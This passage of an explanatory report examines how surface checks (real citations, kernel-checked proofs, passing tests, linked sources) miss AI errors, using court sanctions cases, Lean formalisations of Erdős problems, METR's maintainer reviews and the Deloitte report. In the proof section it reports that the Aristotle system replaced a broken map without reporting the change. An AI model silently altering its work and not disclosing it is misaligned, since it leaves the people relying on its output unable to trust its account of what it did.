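| Temporality | The *Casey* standard given as current law (Lexis+ AI) | A fixed answer key doesn't record when a rule was valid |
| Procedural posture | A trial court's test for awarding legal fees presented as the test on appeal (Lexis+ AI) | The rule is real but belongs to another stage |
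| False-premise compliance | An answer that accepts that Justice Ginsburg dissented from the same-sex marriage decision, which Ginsburg joined (Ask Practical Law AI) | The answer fits the question |
| Epistemic overreach | A 30-day limit for a housing claim, given without asking where the tenant lives | Part of the answer may be true |

Taranukhin and Shwartz compare their framework with two existing benchmarks. LegalHalBench, which covers Chinese law, scores whether the statutes in an answer exist and are relevant, and whether its legal claims are true. CitaLaw scores whether each citation supports the sentence it is attached to. The answer with the wrong appeal deadline would score well on relevance, because the rule it cites covers civil appeals. It would also pass or partly pass CitaLaw's test, because the 30-day deadline appears in the rule.

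That comparison is a little unfair to LegalHalBench, since a score for true claims could mark the deadline as wrong if the answer key accounted for federal agencies. But a developer can't tell from a single mark for a false claim whether the tool found the wrong rule or misapplied the right one. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept that both benchmarks measure necessary parts of warrant.

To try out their labels, they wrote six questions and three short answers to each. One answer stated a default rule, one refused to help, and one gave only what the law supported, with conditions or a request for missing facts. From these 18 answers, they drew 42 pairs of a claim and an authority. They also labelled whether each answer was adequate, because a refusal can be free of false claims and still be useless. The table counts the summary labels for the 18 answers.

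| Type of answer | Passed on existence and topic | Claims had warrant | Adequate response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default rule | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Refusal | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Qualified answer | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

All 18 answers would pass a check for real, relevant sources, but only seven were adequate. The one default answer that succeeded was about an appeal against a private company.

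The contrast is partly built in, because Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote the answers themselves and deliberately made the first check easy to pass. Two of the five bad default answers, as printed, name no source. They pass the existence check only because they contain no invented citation, so they are not examples of real law cited for the wrong proposition.

The pilot shows that an answer can pass on existence and fail on warrant. Taranukhin and Shwartz say it doesn't measure how often deployed systems fail. They add that their case would be weaker if warrant scores rarely changed the verdict from existing measures. To check this, they suggest a first benchmark of 250 questions, which they estimate would take experts 125 to 250 hours to build.

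## What happened when lawyers fixed the citations and kept the argument?

A brief filed in court usually has at least one critical reader, while a chatbot's answer about the law may have none. The opposing lawyer has good reason to look up the cases cited in the brief, and the judge can order whoever signed it to explain. Court records therefore show what people do after being told that an AI tool got the law wrong, which tests of the tools can't show.

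Invented citations first drew wide attention in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 federal case in New York. A lawyer asked ChatGPT for cases that supported an argument, and it made some up. *Lawyer cites fake cases invented by ChatGPT, judge is not amused* (Willison, 2023) recounts that when the court asked for copies of the opinions, the lawyers had ChatGPT write those too and filed them. Checking whether the cases existed would have exposed every one of them. By February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was describing a problem that often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law, according to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026).

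### A correction in one day

*Leiske v. Kidd* is a dispute in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which handles the state's corporate cases. It concerns advancement, in which a company pays someone's legal costs while a case is ongoing. A magistrate ruled for the plaintiffs, the defendants objected, and on January 22, 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyers filed a brief defending the ruling.

Lori Will (2026), the judge who heard the objections, recounts what happened next in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, an order to the lawyers dated July 1. On January 27, the defendants' lawyers reported that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The next day, the plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using a generative AI tool to revise the text without verifying the citations, attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review, and filed a corrected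 brief.

The corrected brief still contained the false statements of law, but without quotation marks. The defendants' lawyers wrote to the court again, objecting that the correction treated the errors "as if they are typographical only", and listed those that remained. On January 29, the plaintiffs' lawyer replied that the cited authorities "are real" and "support the arguments advanced". The lawyer also accused the other side of seeking a "litigation advantage" and of going to the court without discussing the errors first. Will later wrote that there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer gives a court false citations.

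One authority the corrected brief cited was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a 2002 decision of the same court. The brief used it to show that Delaware courts recognise that fiduciaries (people such as company directors, who must act in a company's interest) nearly always have a personal financial stake in line with the company's. *Perconti* is real, but Will found that it does not contain that idea. The case concerns the use of corporate funds for someone's personal benefit.

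A database search would have confirmed the case name, the court and the year. Someone who skimmed the opinion might also have thought it relevant, since both the case and the claim concern company insiders' personal finances. To find the error, a reader had to check the whole opinion for the idea and find it missing, which takes longer than confirming that a particular sentence appears.

The plaintiffs still won on February 2, when Will upheld the magistrate's ruling and left the question of the false citations for later. As with the vaccine figure that an AI agent attributed to an eye study, the misgrounded claims did not make the conclusion wrong. But they made more work for the defendants' lawyers, who had to check the brief twice, and for the court, which was still dealing with it in November.

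### Who had read the cases

In the July order, Will told the lawyer and the law firm to explain why they should not face sanctions. Will asked what instructions the paralegal had received and whether any lawyer had verified the cited text. The lawyer also had to explain why the correction removed the quotation marks but kept the flawed propositions, and say whether the lawyer had personally read the opinions when making it.

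Both apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case*. In August another law firm asked to give the court more facts about what it called inconsistencies in their account, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*.

Will ruled on November 13. The lawyer had to pay the court $2,500 for carelessly failing to verify the brief, but the firm received no penalty, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*, which relies on a Law360 report.

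*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a trial of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool the firm had not approved for general use. The lawyer used it to help draft and condense arguments, and left the citation checking to a junior attorney and a paralegal.

Perplexity searches for documents before it writes, so the case fits the pattern in tests of legal research tools, where search made real citations common but did not make the descriptions of the sources reliable. Condensing may add another risk, because a model that shortens a paragraph about three cases into one sentence with three citations has to decide what the cases have in common. Will called what remained after the correction "fabricated legal synthesis", which fits this explanation, but it is only a guess, since Perplexity may have introduced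 the errors at any stage.

### Other repairs and excuses

In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon where the court ruled on the problem in December 2025, the lawyers removed more than those in the Delaware case did. They deleted the fake cases but left the statements of law in place. A careful reader can at least see that a legal claim with no citation needs one. The corrected Delaware brief gave less warning because its *Perconti* claim had a genuine citation.

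Some lawyers did not correct their errors. In *Kaur v. Desso* (2025), an immigration case in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of New York, a lawyer attributed invented quotations to two real Supreme Court decisions and claimed that the Court had "explicitly" stated the point in one of them. The government noted the errors in its brief, but the lawyer neither corrected nor mentioned them.

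A federal prosecutor offered a false explanation instead. In November 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Professional Responsibility, which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers, revealed that it had referred two of them for possible discipline over their use of AI (ABA Journal, *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use*, 2026). One had uploaded confidential documents to a public AI platform. According to Brinsa's account of the office's summary, the other had filed a document with fabricated quotations and misstated holdings. When the court ordered the government to respond, this prosecutor said a draft had been filed by mistake and did not mention AI. The office found that the prosecutor had knowingly violated the duty of candour to the court.

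The summary gives no names, but its facts match a lawsuit in North Carolina by Derence Fivehouse, a retired Air Force colonel, over health coverage for a class of drugs used for diabetes and weight loss. Fivehouse, who had also worked for the Air Force as a civilian attorney, alerted the court in December 2025, according to Law360's *Judge Publicly Scolds 'Disgraced' Ex-Prosecutor For AI Errors*. The prosecutor blamed an unfinished draft, then apologised at a hearing in March and offered to resign.

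According to Klemchuk's *More Than a Fine*, the prosecutor had misquoted an opinion from the federal appeals court that covers North Carolina, credited other cases with quotations they don't contain, and misdescribed some decisions. The judge found that the prosecutor had intentionally submitted a brief containing false material, but imposed no fine, partly because the prosecutor had already lost their job over the incident. The prosecutor was dishonest about where the errors came from, so the case is better evidence of how people protect themselves than of how they read citations.

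*United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals case in the Sixth Circuit, involved an AI tool sold to lawyers. The case and the error rates researchers have measured in such tools suggest that the problem isn't limited to general-purpose chatbots.

Reason's *AI-Generated Briefing Must Be Cite-Checked by Lawyer, Not Just a Paralegal* (2026) quotes at length from *Del Biaggio v. Bansen*, a California Court of Appeal decision. A lawyer had added AI-supplied quotations to a brief during breaks in another trial and asked a paralegal to verify them, but the paralegal thought the lawyer already had. After the other side pointed out the problem, the lawyer took more than three months to withdraw the misstatements, and did so only days before oral argument. The court ordered the lawyer to pay $1,500.

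The judges thought the quotations themselves should have raised suspicion. The quotations stated exactly the proposition the lawyer wanted, and one supposedly came from the California Supreme Court 26 years earlier, yet the lawyer had not found them when researching the same issue in the trial court. An expert is more likely than a layperson to notice this kind of problem, because an expert has some idea of what authorities the field contains and should find it odd that nobody has cited a perfect one before.

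### What a list of court cases can count

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It held 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026. The database distinguishes fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities, and a case can involve more than one of these. In tracker figures Demir reported the same month, 42% of matters involved a misrepresented authority.

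Such counts can't give a failure rate, and the 42% doesn't reliably show the mix of errors either. A matter enters the list only if a court notices an error and connects it with AI, and both are easier when the error is an invented case.

The invented figures below show how much this could matter. To keep the example simple, no filing contains both kinds of error.

| | Invented case | Real case misdescribed |
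|---|---|---|
| Filings with the error | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share that courts notice | 60% | 10% |
| Filings on the list | 600 | 200 |

Misdescribed cases make up two thirds of the bad filings but only a quarter of the list. If courts read more carefully and noticed 30% of the misdescribed cases, the list would have 600 of each kind. Misdescribed cases would then make up half the list, without any change in what lawyers filed.

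An order from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania offers one example of what opposing lawyers report. The court found eight places in a November 2025 motion where the lawyers had cited authorities that didn't support the proposition or came from the wrong jurisdiction, or had quoted inaccurately. It started drafting an order about them but waited to see whether the other side would use false citations too. The other side did not, and in its response it flagged one quotation that did not exist. Its lawyers may have noticed more errors and decided that only the quotation was worth raising, but a judge who relied on them still wouldn't have heard about the misused authorities.

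Invented material can also lead a court to subtler errors. In *Leiske* and the Fivehouse case, misdescribed decisions came to light alongside fabricated citations or quotations. A judge who has found one fake has a reason to read everything else. A brief that misdescribes decisions but cites only real cases and quotes them exactly gives the judge no such reason, so a list of this kind probably undercounts those briefs most.

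A judge who notices that a real case has been misdescribed may still not suspect AI. Lawyers stretched precedents long before chatbots, and this looks the same whoever wrote it. An invented case is much harder to explain as ordinary advocacy. If the judge already knows that AI was used, the judge may make the opposite mistake and blame the tool for the lawyer's own misreading.

### What lawyers have to certify

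Lawyers already vouch for their briefs by signing them. Under Rule 11(b) of the Delaware Court of Chancery, whoever presents a document certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal contentions "are warranted by existing law". Will held in *Leiske* that lawyers cannot delegate the duty to inquire, whether to a paralegal or to software.

Some judges have added requirements for the use of AI. Will did so in April 2025 in the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Daniel Jaiyong An v. Archblock*, after a litigant without a lawyer used AI to write a motion. Some of the citations were invented, and others were to real cases that did not support the stated points, according to the Delaware law firm Morris James (2025). The litigant wrongly claimed to have confirmed every citation and maintained that the authorities were "directly relevant and on point", to which Will replied in the court's decision,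 "That is untrue".

Will imposed no sanction but ordered the litigant to attach a sworn certificate to any later filing prepared with AI. The certificate had to name the tool, identify the passages the tool wrote, and confirm that a human had reviewed them, including whether each citation was accurate and whether the authority "stands for the cited proposition". In December 2025, a magistrate in the same court imposed almost the same terms in another case, *Dorsey v Jones* (Wright, 2025). Another Delaware judge ordered a self-represented plaintiff to certify any future use of AI although there was no clear showing of hallucinations, according to a list of such orders kept by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

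A requirement's wording about the cited proposition makes a large difference. The table applies three possible requirements to the *Perconti* citation as it stood in the corrected brief.

| What the lawyer certifies | Work needed | The *Perconti* citation |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A database search | Passes |
| Any quotation is exact | Comparing the words | Passes, because the brief no longer claims to quote |
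| The case stands for the proposition | Reading the opinion | Fails |

A lawyer who had to certify only that authorities exist could have certified *Perconti* in good faith. Such a rule would have been enough to catch the fabricated cases in *Mata*, and software could do most of the checking. But busy lawyers might then think they have finished once a search finds every authority they cited.

One lawyer might take a requirement to certify "accuracy" to mean that the case name, court and page number are right, while another might take it to mean that the description of the holding is right. The State Bar of California avoids some of this ambiguity by telling lawyers to review AI output for accuracy "including but not limited to analysis and citations". The judges in *Del Biaggio* relied on this guidance and on an earlier California decision that lawyers have a duty to read the authorities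 they cite and determine that those authorities support the propositions claimed.

Courts can punish filings that misdescribe cases without requiring a special certificate. In February 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) held that five lawyers had violated the federal version of Rule 11(b) by signing filings with fabricated and misrepresented authority. It excused one of them from further sanctions and sanctioned the others in proportion to their roles. The *An* certificate mainly spells out the work that the existing duty involves. It can't ensure that anyone does that work, since a litigant who wrongly claims to have confirmed every citation could also wrongly sign a certificate.

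It is harder to decide what to expect of people without legal training. Keystone Law's *What does Ayinde tell us about the use of AI* quotes a decision by a British official who hears trade mark appeals. He held that litigants who represent themselves must not supply fabricated authorities, however inexperienced they are, but should not be punished for honestly misunderstanding what a case stands for. This is close to requiring them to check that a case exists but not that it supports their argument, which is fair to a layperson who can do only the first. The opponent still has to deal with the misread case, though, and as AI tools invent fewer citations, a larger share of the errors in laypeople's filings will be ones this approach forgives.

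### Why the argument stayed

The public record of the *Leiske* correction fits several other explanations at least as well as trust transfer. The correction looks like trust transfer because the lawyer wrote in the same letter that the authorities were real and that they supported the argument, as though the first point helped with the second. But showing trust transfer would require evidence that the lawyer believed the descriptions because the citations had proved genuine.

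Haste is the simplest explanation. The corrected brief came one day after the defendants' complaint, and the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* was in the middle of a trial. According to the AI Incident Database, the prosecutor in the Fivehouse case turned to AI after losing an earlier draft. Deleting quotation marks takes minutes, but rewriting an argument around what the cases hold might take days and might leave no argument to make. Haste doesn't explain everything, however, since the lawyer in *Del Biaggio* had three months to make the correction.

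Delegation is another explanation. Klemchuk's *Sanctions for Misuse of AI in Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes a case in which the lead lawyer did not consider reading the cited cases part of the final review. The brief cited 58 cases. At the 19 minutes per case assumed by an Above the Law columnist, checking them all would take about 18 hours, which helps explain why senior lawyers delegate the job. A junior told to "check the citations" may then confirm only names and page numbers, while the senior assumes that somebody has read the opinions. This can happen without anyone inferring anything from an accurate citation.

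The firm in that case had about 440 lawyers. Several of them, including the one who drafted the brief, had published articles on the dangers of AI. Knowing about the risk evidently wasn't enough, just as chairing an AI subcommittee wasn't enough in Delaware.

Lawyers under threat of sanctions also have a motive to defend what they filed. After *Mata*, the accusation they most need to answer is that they cited cases that don't exist, and they can answer it by saying "the authorities are real." If they conceded that a real case doesn't support the point they cited it for, they would be admitting a second error and giving up part of the client's argument. The lawyer in *Leiske* may have believed the January 29 letter, or may have been arguing a position.

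Two lawyers came close to asking judges for trust transfer. The lead lawyer with 58 cases argued that only one of those cases was at fault. In the New York appeal *LeTennier*, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations and many misrepresentations told the judges that 90% of the citations were accurate. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the judges were not impressed and imposed a $5,000 sanction for that conduct. They had good reason, since 23 invented citations are much better evidence of how the lawyer prepared the papers than a couple of hundred genuine ones.

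The timing in *Leiske* also counts against trust transfer, at least as an explanation of the correction. By January 28, the lawyer knew that the tool had made up citations and quotations. If the lawyer's trust in the rest of the brief had depended on the accuracy of those details, it should have fallen. Instead, the lawyer kept the descriptions, which is closer to what Crichton's newspaper reader does after noticing errors in one article and still trusting the next.

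Trust transfer may be a greater danger for people who see a brief only after such a correction. The defendants' lawyers compared the new version with the old one and with the cases. A reader who saw only the new version would have found *Perconti* in a database, with the right court and year, and would have seen no sign that the sentence before the citation had been in quotation marks.

Will asked whether the lawyer had read the opinions before filing the correction, and the answer would help separate these explanations. If the lawyer had read *Perconti* closely and still kept the claim, self-defence would be more likely. If the lawyer had only confirmed that the case existed, trust transfer and haste would both remain possible. Research databases often record which documents a user opened and when, so a court could sometimes check the answer.

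But a larger collection of such cases would still have no comparison group. When a lawyer confirms that a case is real, reads it anyway and deletes the claim, no judge hears about it. Nobody can tell from court records how much a genuine citation contributed to an error without also knowing how often lawyers catch such errors, and whether they catch them less often when the citation is genuine.

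## What do passed tests, checked proofs and sourced reports leave unexamined?

A lawyer who confirms that a case is real learns little about the argument that cites it. Mathematics and programming have much stronger checks. Software can verify every step of a proof, and programmers can run new code against hundreds of tests. But people still have to judge whether the proof answers the intended question and whether the code is fit to use.

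### A correct proof of the easier problem

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical theorems and proofs. Its kernel, a small program, checks each step of a proof, and a proof that it accepts is correct. Such checking is especially valuable for mathematics written by AI. When Google DeepMind graded 200 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, only 6.5% were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026).

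But the kernel can only check that a proof establishes the formal statement it comes with. Somebody has to write that statement, and it may not match the question people had in mind.

In November 2025 the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave Erdős Problem 124 to Aristotle, a theorem-proving system made by Harmonic. Aristotle found a correct proof within hours. The news soon reached a forum for Lean users, in the thread *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). Within an hour, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the problem to confirm that the formal statement was right. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, replied that Erdős had asked two versions of the problem. Aristotle had solved the easier one, and its proof did not appear to apply to the harder one in the original paper.

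The difference between the versions is small on the page. Take a few whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 7, and list all their powers in order. The problem asks whether adding items from the list, using each at most once, can produce every large enough whole number. The starting numbers d₁, d₂ and so on must satisfy

Σ 1/(dᵢ − 1) ≥ 1

as 3, 4 and 7 do, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. In the easy version, the list includes each number to the power of zero, so it begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16. The harder version leaves out the 1s, or even more of the small powers.

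With the 1s, the proof takes a few lines. Let N be any item on the list after the 1s. The powers of d that are smaller than N add up to at least (N − 1)/(d − 1). All the smaller items together therefore add up to at least

(N − 1) × Σ 1/(dᵢ − 1) ≥ N − 1

So no item exceeds the sum of the earlier ones by more than 1. Sums of items from such a list can produce every positive whole number, a known result called Brown's criterion. The argument depends on the 1s because no sum of 3, 4, 7 and larger numbers equals 1 or 2.

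Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao said Erdős had omitted a key hypothesis. Erdős may have miswritten the problem when he posed the easy version in two problem collections in 1997, but Bloom called this pure speculation. Erdős and three co-authors didn't mention the easy solution in their 1996 paper, which is weak evidence that they had overlooked it. The software could not have settled whether Erdős miswrote the problem, because that depends on what he meant.

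The formal statement, taken from Formal Conjectures, also had a fault. Formal Conjectures is a public collection of problems written in Lean, which Google DeepMind maintains. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), the paper that describes the collection, says that the statement at first included an unintended hypothesis. Aristotle's proof happened not to use this hypothesis. If it had, the kernel would still have accepted the proof, but the theorem would have covered fewer cases than the problem.

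### Where formal statements go wrong

*Formal Conjectures* divides unfaithful statements into three levels. The person writing the Lean code may mistranslate a clear problem, the problem may leave out a detail that mathematicians take for granted, or the written problem may not be what its author intended. The extra hypothesis in Problem 124 looks like a mistranslation. If Tao is right about the omission, the problem's source also contained an error.

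Contributors fixed 291 unfaithful statements in a collection that now holds 7,559. At least 83% of the 291 were translation errors, which someone who reads both Lean and ordinary mathematics can find by comparing the two texts. Dividing 291 by 7,559 doesn't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many faults remain.

The remaining errors are harder to find because the informal text can itself be incomplete or vague. Erdős Problem 978 originally asked whether a polynomial takes infinitely many values with no large repeated factor of a certain kind. Repeated attempts to write this in Lean showed that the question needed several more conditions. Problem 728 was vague, and in January 2026 Aristotle proved one reading of it before forum members settled on another as the intended one. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), a mathematician asked GPT-5.2 Pro the next day whether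 the argument could be extended to that version, and the extended argument resolved the problem.

Google DeepMind's team looks for these faults partly by running theorem provers on the whole collection. When people inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs, they mostly find misstated problems. A prover's success on an open problem has therefore been a reason to reread the statement, but it will become a weaker sign of a fault as provers solve more correctly stated problems.

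How much a reader can inspect varies greatly. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Its formal statement in Lean takes about a line and uses only whole numbers, addition and powers. Someone who knows a little Lean can confirm that this line matches what Fermat meant, even if they couldn't follow a proof.

The Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture also has a short statement, which is that two quantities attached to a certain kind of curve are equal. But Buzzard pointed out in the forum thread that Lean's main mathematical library didn't yet define either quantity. Anyone who formalises the conjecture has to write those definitions first, and a reader has to check them all before trusting the one-line statement.

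Writing the statement before anyone has a proof gives some protection against adjusting it to fit the proof. In 2026 mathematicians confirmed a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial maps have polynomial inverses, using a statement that was in Formal Conjectures before the counterexample was found.

A formal statement can accurately express a problem and still differ from the question most people care about. OpenAI proved that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The formal proof uses the Formal Conjectures statement with only technical changes. It establishes two of the four alternatives in the official Millennium Prize problem. In the other two, smooth solutions always exist when there is no outside force, and the proof doesn't settle whether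 that is true.

Checking a formal proof doesn't check the prose that accompanies it. For *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026), ChatGPT drafted a proof and Aristotle wrote a formal version in Lean. The mathematicians noticed only afterwards that ChatGPT's draft had a gap, because a map that was supposed to send different inputs to different outputs did not. Aristotle had replaced the map with one that worked, without reporting the change. The mathematicians had to translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language to find out why the theorem was true.

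Even with these problems, a checked proof leaves much less to judge than a legal brief does. A mathematician relying on the proof can ignore the argument and read only the statement and its definitions, but this takes expertise. In the benchmark *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 problems had no existing formal statement, so software drafted one for each, and one of the researchers checked that each draft represented the original problem.

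### Code that passes its tests

A software test runs code on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. It is a weaker check than a proof because it covers only those inputs, and it usually doesn't show whether other programmers can read or maintain the code.

*Research Update* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, measured what tests miss. METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the maintainers' own tests 38% of the time (plus or minus 19 percentage points). METR's staff then reviewed one attempt on each of 15 tasks and judged that none was ready to merge into the project without changes.

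| Problem found | In the 11 attempts that failed tests | In the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or poor | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

In this small sample, passing the tests was good evidence that the code did its main job, but little or no evidence about its documentation or formatting. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix an attempt that had passed, about a third of the time the maintainers took to do a task themselves, so the code was still useful.

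Four passing attempts is a small sample, and the reviewers didn't maintain the projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) improved on both points. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told who or what had written them. The changes came from five models working on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems scored by automated tests. Of the 296 changes, 265 had passed the tests.

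METR also resubmitted 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, perhaps because reviewers were fussy or inconsistent, or because standards had changed. They accepted roughly a third to a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. After adjusting for the acceptance rate for human changes, METR concluded that about half of the passing AI changes would not be merged.

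Some objections concerned style, such as verbose code or code that ignored a project's conventions. More seriously, maintainers said that some changes didn't fix the reported problem or broke other code. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* stresses how many rejections were for functional errors like these. A user who cares only whether a program works could ignore the complaints about style, but not the functional errors.

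The kinds of failure changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more cases where passing code didn't do its main job. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would once have failed the tests had only quality problems, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality.

It's not clear whether the gap was closing. After adjustment, scores from maintainers rose about 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference could be due to chance. When METR counted only models that led the field on release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was released in September 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, and the study can't show whether maintainers would accept more of the newer models' work.

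METR doesn't treat the gap as a fixed limit on what AI can do. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer would normally revise a change after a maintainer objected. Better instructions might also fix many of the quality problems. The result is mainly a warning against reading a test score as the share of real problems a model can solve. Developers also use test results to train models.

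Tests can also reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular change, so a different solution that works just as well may fail. METR had maintainers look at changes that failed for 27 problems and found this in only one.

### Summaries that say too much

A research summary has no equivalent of the kernel or the test suite. A reader can compare its figures with the paper, but even if they all match, the conclusion may still be stronger than the evidence supports.

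Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in 200 adults under 60, and a chatbot summarises this as "the drug lowers blood pressure." The drug, the outcome and the direction of the effect are correct, but the summary omits the age limit. A doctor treating an 80-year-old could therefore take it as evidence about that patient.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. Summaries from most models contained broader conclusions than the originals, even when the researchers asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

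People overgeneralise too, so Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with human-written ones. The odds of a broad generalisation were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries. The abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are not probabilities, and the wording overstates the difference if such generalisations are common. If 20% of human summaries overgeneralised, the same odds ratio would mean that 55% of the models' summaries did, which is still a large difference but under three times as many. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures may not hold for current models.

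A reader could catch this kind of error by comparing the summary with the paper and looking for missing limits, but people often ask for a summary because they don't intend to read the paper. It takes no special training to notice that "adults under 60" is missing, though it is harder to tell whether the omission matters, because a drug may work much the same way at every age.

### A valid link in a medical answer

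Medical chatbots add links to their claims, so readers can at least confirm that a source exists. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health misinformation, describes SourceCheckup, a test of whether cited sources support the medical statements in chatbots' answers. Sources with valid links did not always fully support an answer, even when the model had retrieved documents before writing. Jeong's audit found the same problem in biomedical agents' citations.

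The paper also addresses whether a source is adequate for the user's situation. Adequacy depends on the study's design, its date and the people it covered. A dose quoted correctly from a trial in adults may be wrong for a child. As with the 30-day limit for appeals, the source supports the sentence but doesn't apply to the person asking.

*Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* notes that retrieval can improve medical answers but still leaves false statements in them. The paper's method splits an answer into single claims and checks each against the sources. This could catch a wrong dose, but because it checks only the claims in the answer, it can easily miss a warning that the answer leaves out.

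In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described in interviews how they validated a model's output. Some looked at the reliability and methods of the cited sources, which gave them a sense of security. Looking at methods takes judgment, but a doctor who checks only that a journal is reputable doesn't know whether the article supports the advice. Interviews can't show how often doctors check only that.

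### Deloitte's false references

Consultants' reports mix all these kinds of evidence. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to review the rules and software that automate penalties for people on unemployment benefits. The report cost A$440,000 and came out in July 2025. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) describes the review's false references, including nonexistent works attributed to two professors and an invented quotation from a judge.

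Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney academic, noticed the problem when he read that a colleague had written a book outside her field. He had never heard of the book and thought it "sounded preposterous" (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Like the California judges who found a lawyer's quotations too convenient, Rudge knew the field well enough to find the reference odd before checking it.

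DEWR's staff had also looked at the references. Three days before the final report was due, they sent Deloitte a list of 12 problems in the footnotes, according to emails that DEWR later released. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. Checking for broken links does not catch a reference to an invented book, because the reference has no link.

Deloitte replaced the report in the autumn and returned the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587. It said the corrections did not affect the "substantive content, findings and recommendations", and DEWR publicly agreed that the substance stood. But in a letter that DEWR released, a deputy secretary had told Deloitte before the correction that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility" of its analysis.

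Deloitte's defence is sound if its findings did not depend on the references. Deloitte's *Statement of Assurance* (2025) says that the review drew on legislation, departmental records, technical briefings and interviews. If Deloitte found a software defect by comparing the code with the law, deleting a footnote to an invented book about the welfare state would not weaken that finding.

Deloitte's account of how the errors arose fits this defence. In a letter released by the Department of Finance, the firm said that its staff had used AI at the end of the project to complete and format citations from a full list of sources, and to shorten a summary of a court case. If so, the false references came after the analysis.

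The defence fails when a finding relied on a false reference. The invented quotation said that officials must be satisfied on the evidence before claiming that someone owes a debt. The report attributed it to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a case about an automated debt scheme, but the orders have no such paragraphs. The principle might well be correct, but any recommendation that relied on the quotation would need another authority to support it.

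| What a finding rested on | After the false reference goes | Does the finding still stand? |
|---|---|---|
| Code, records or interviews | The evidence is unchanged | Yes, if the analysis was sound |
| The false reference alone | No evidence is left | Not until someone finds other support |
| The false reference and other reasons | Part of the evidence is left | Only if the other reasons are enough |

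Rudge suspected that some claims had never had a particular source. In The Guardian's *Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report* (2025), Rudge said that the new version replaced single false references with as many as five to eight real ones. Deloitte said its staff had started from a full list of sources. If so, they should usually have been able to restore the source they originally used for each claim, though they may have added more out of caution. Publishing the original list would help settle whether Rudge was right, because it would show which sources the staff had before they knew they needed replacements.

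A writer who looks for references after reaching a conclusion can usually find some that agree with it. Those references may support the claim, but to judge whether it is sound, a reader also needs to know whether the writer looked for sources that disagreed.

The report may also have misused a real article. In an enquiry that DEWR forwarded to Deloitte, the journalist said that the report gave the wrong title for an article by Terry Carney and used the article to justify principles for designing software, although Carney was arguing against making welfare excessively conditional. If so, correcting the title would still leave the claim citing an article that doesn't support it. DEWR's staff checked the references one by one, marking each "Accurate" or "Review required" and noting missing items, wrong names and wrong dates. That check could catch the wrong title but not the misuse of the article.

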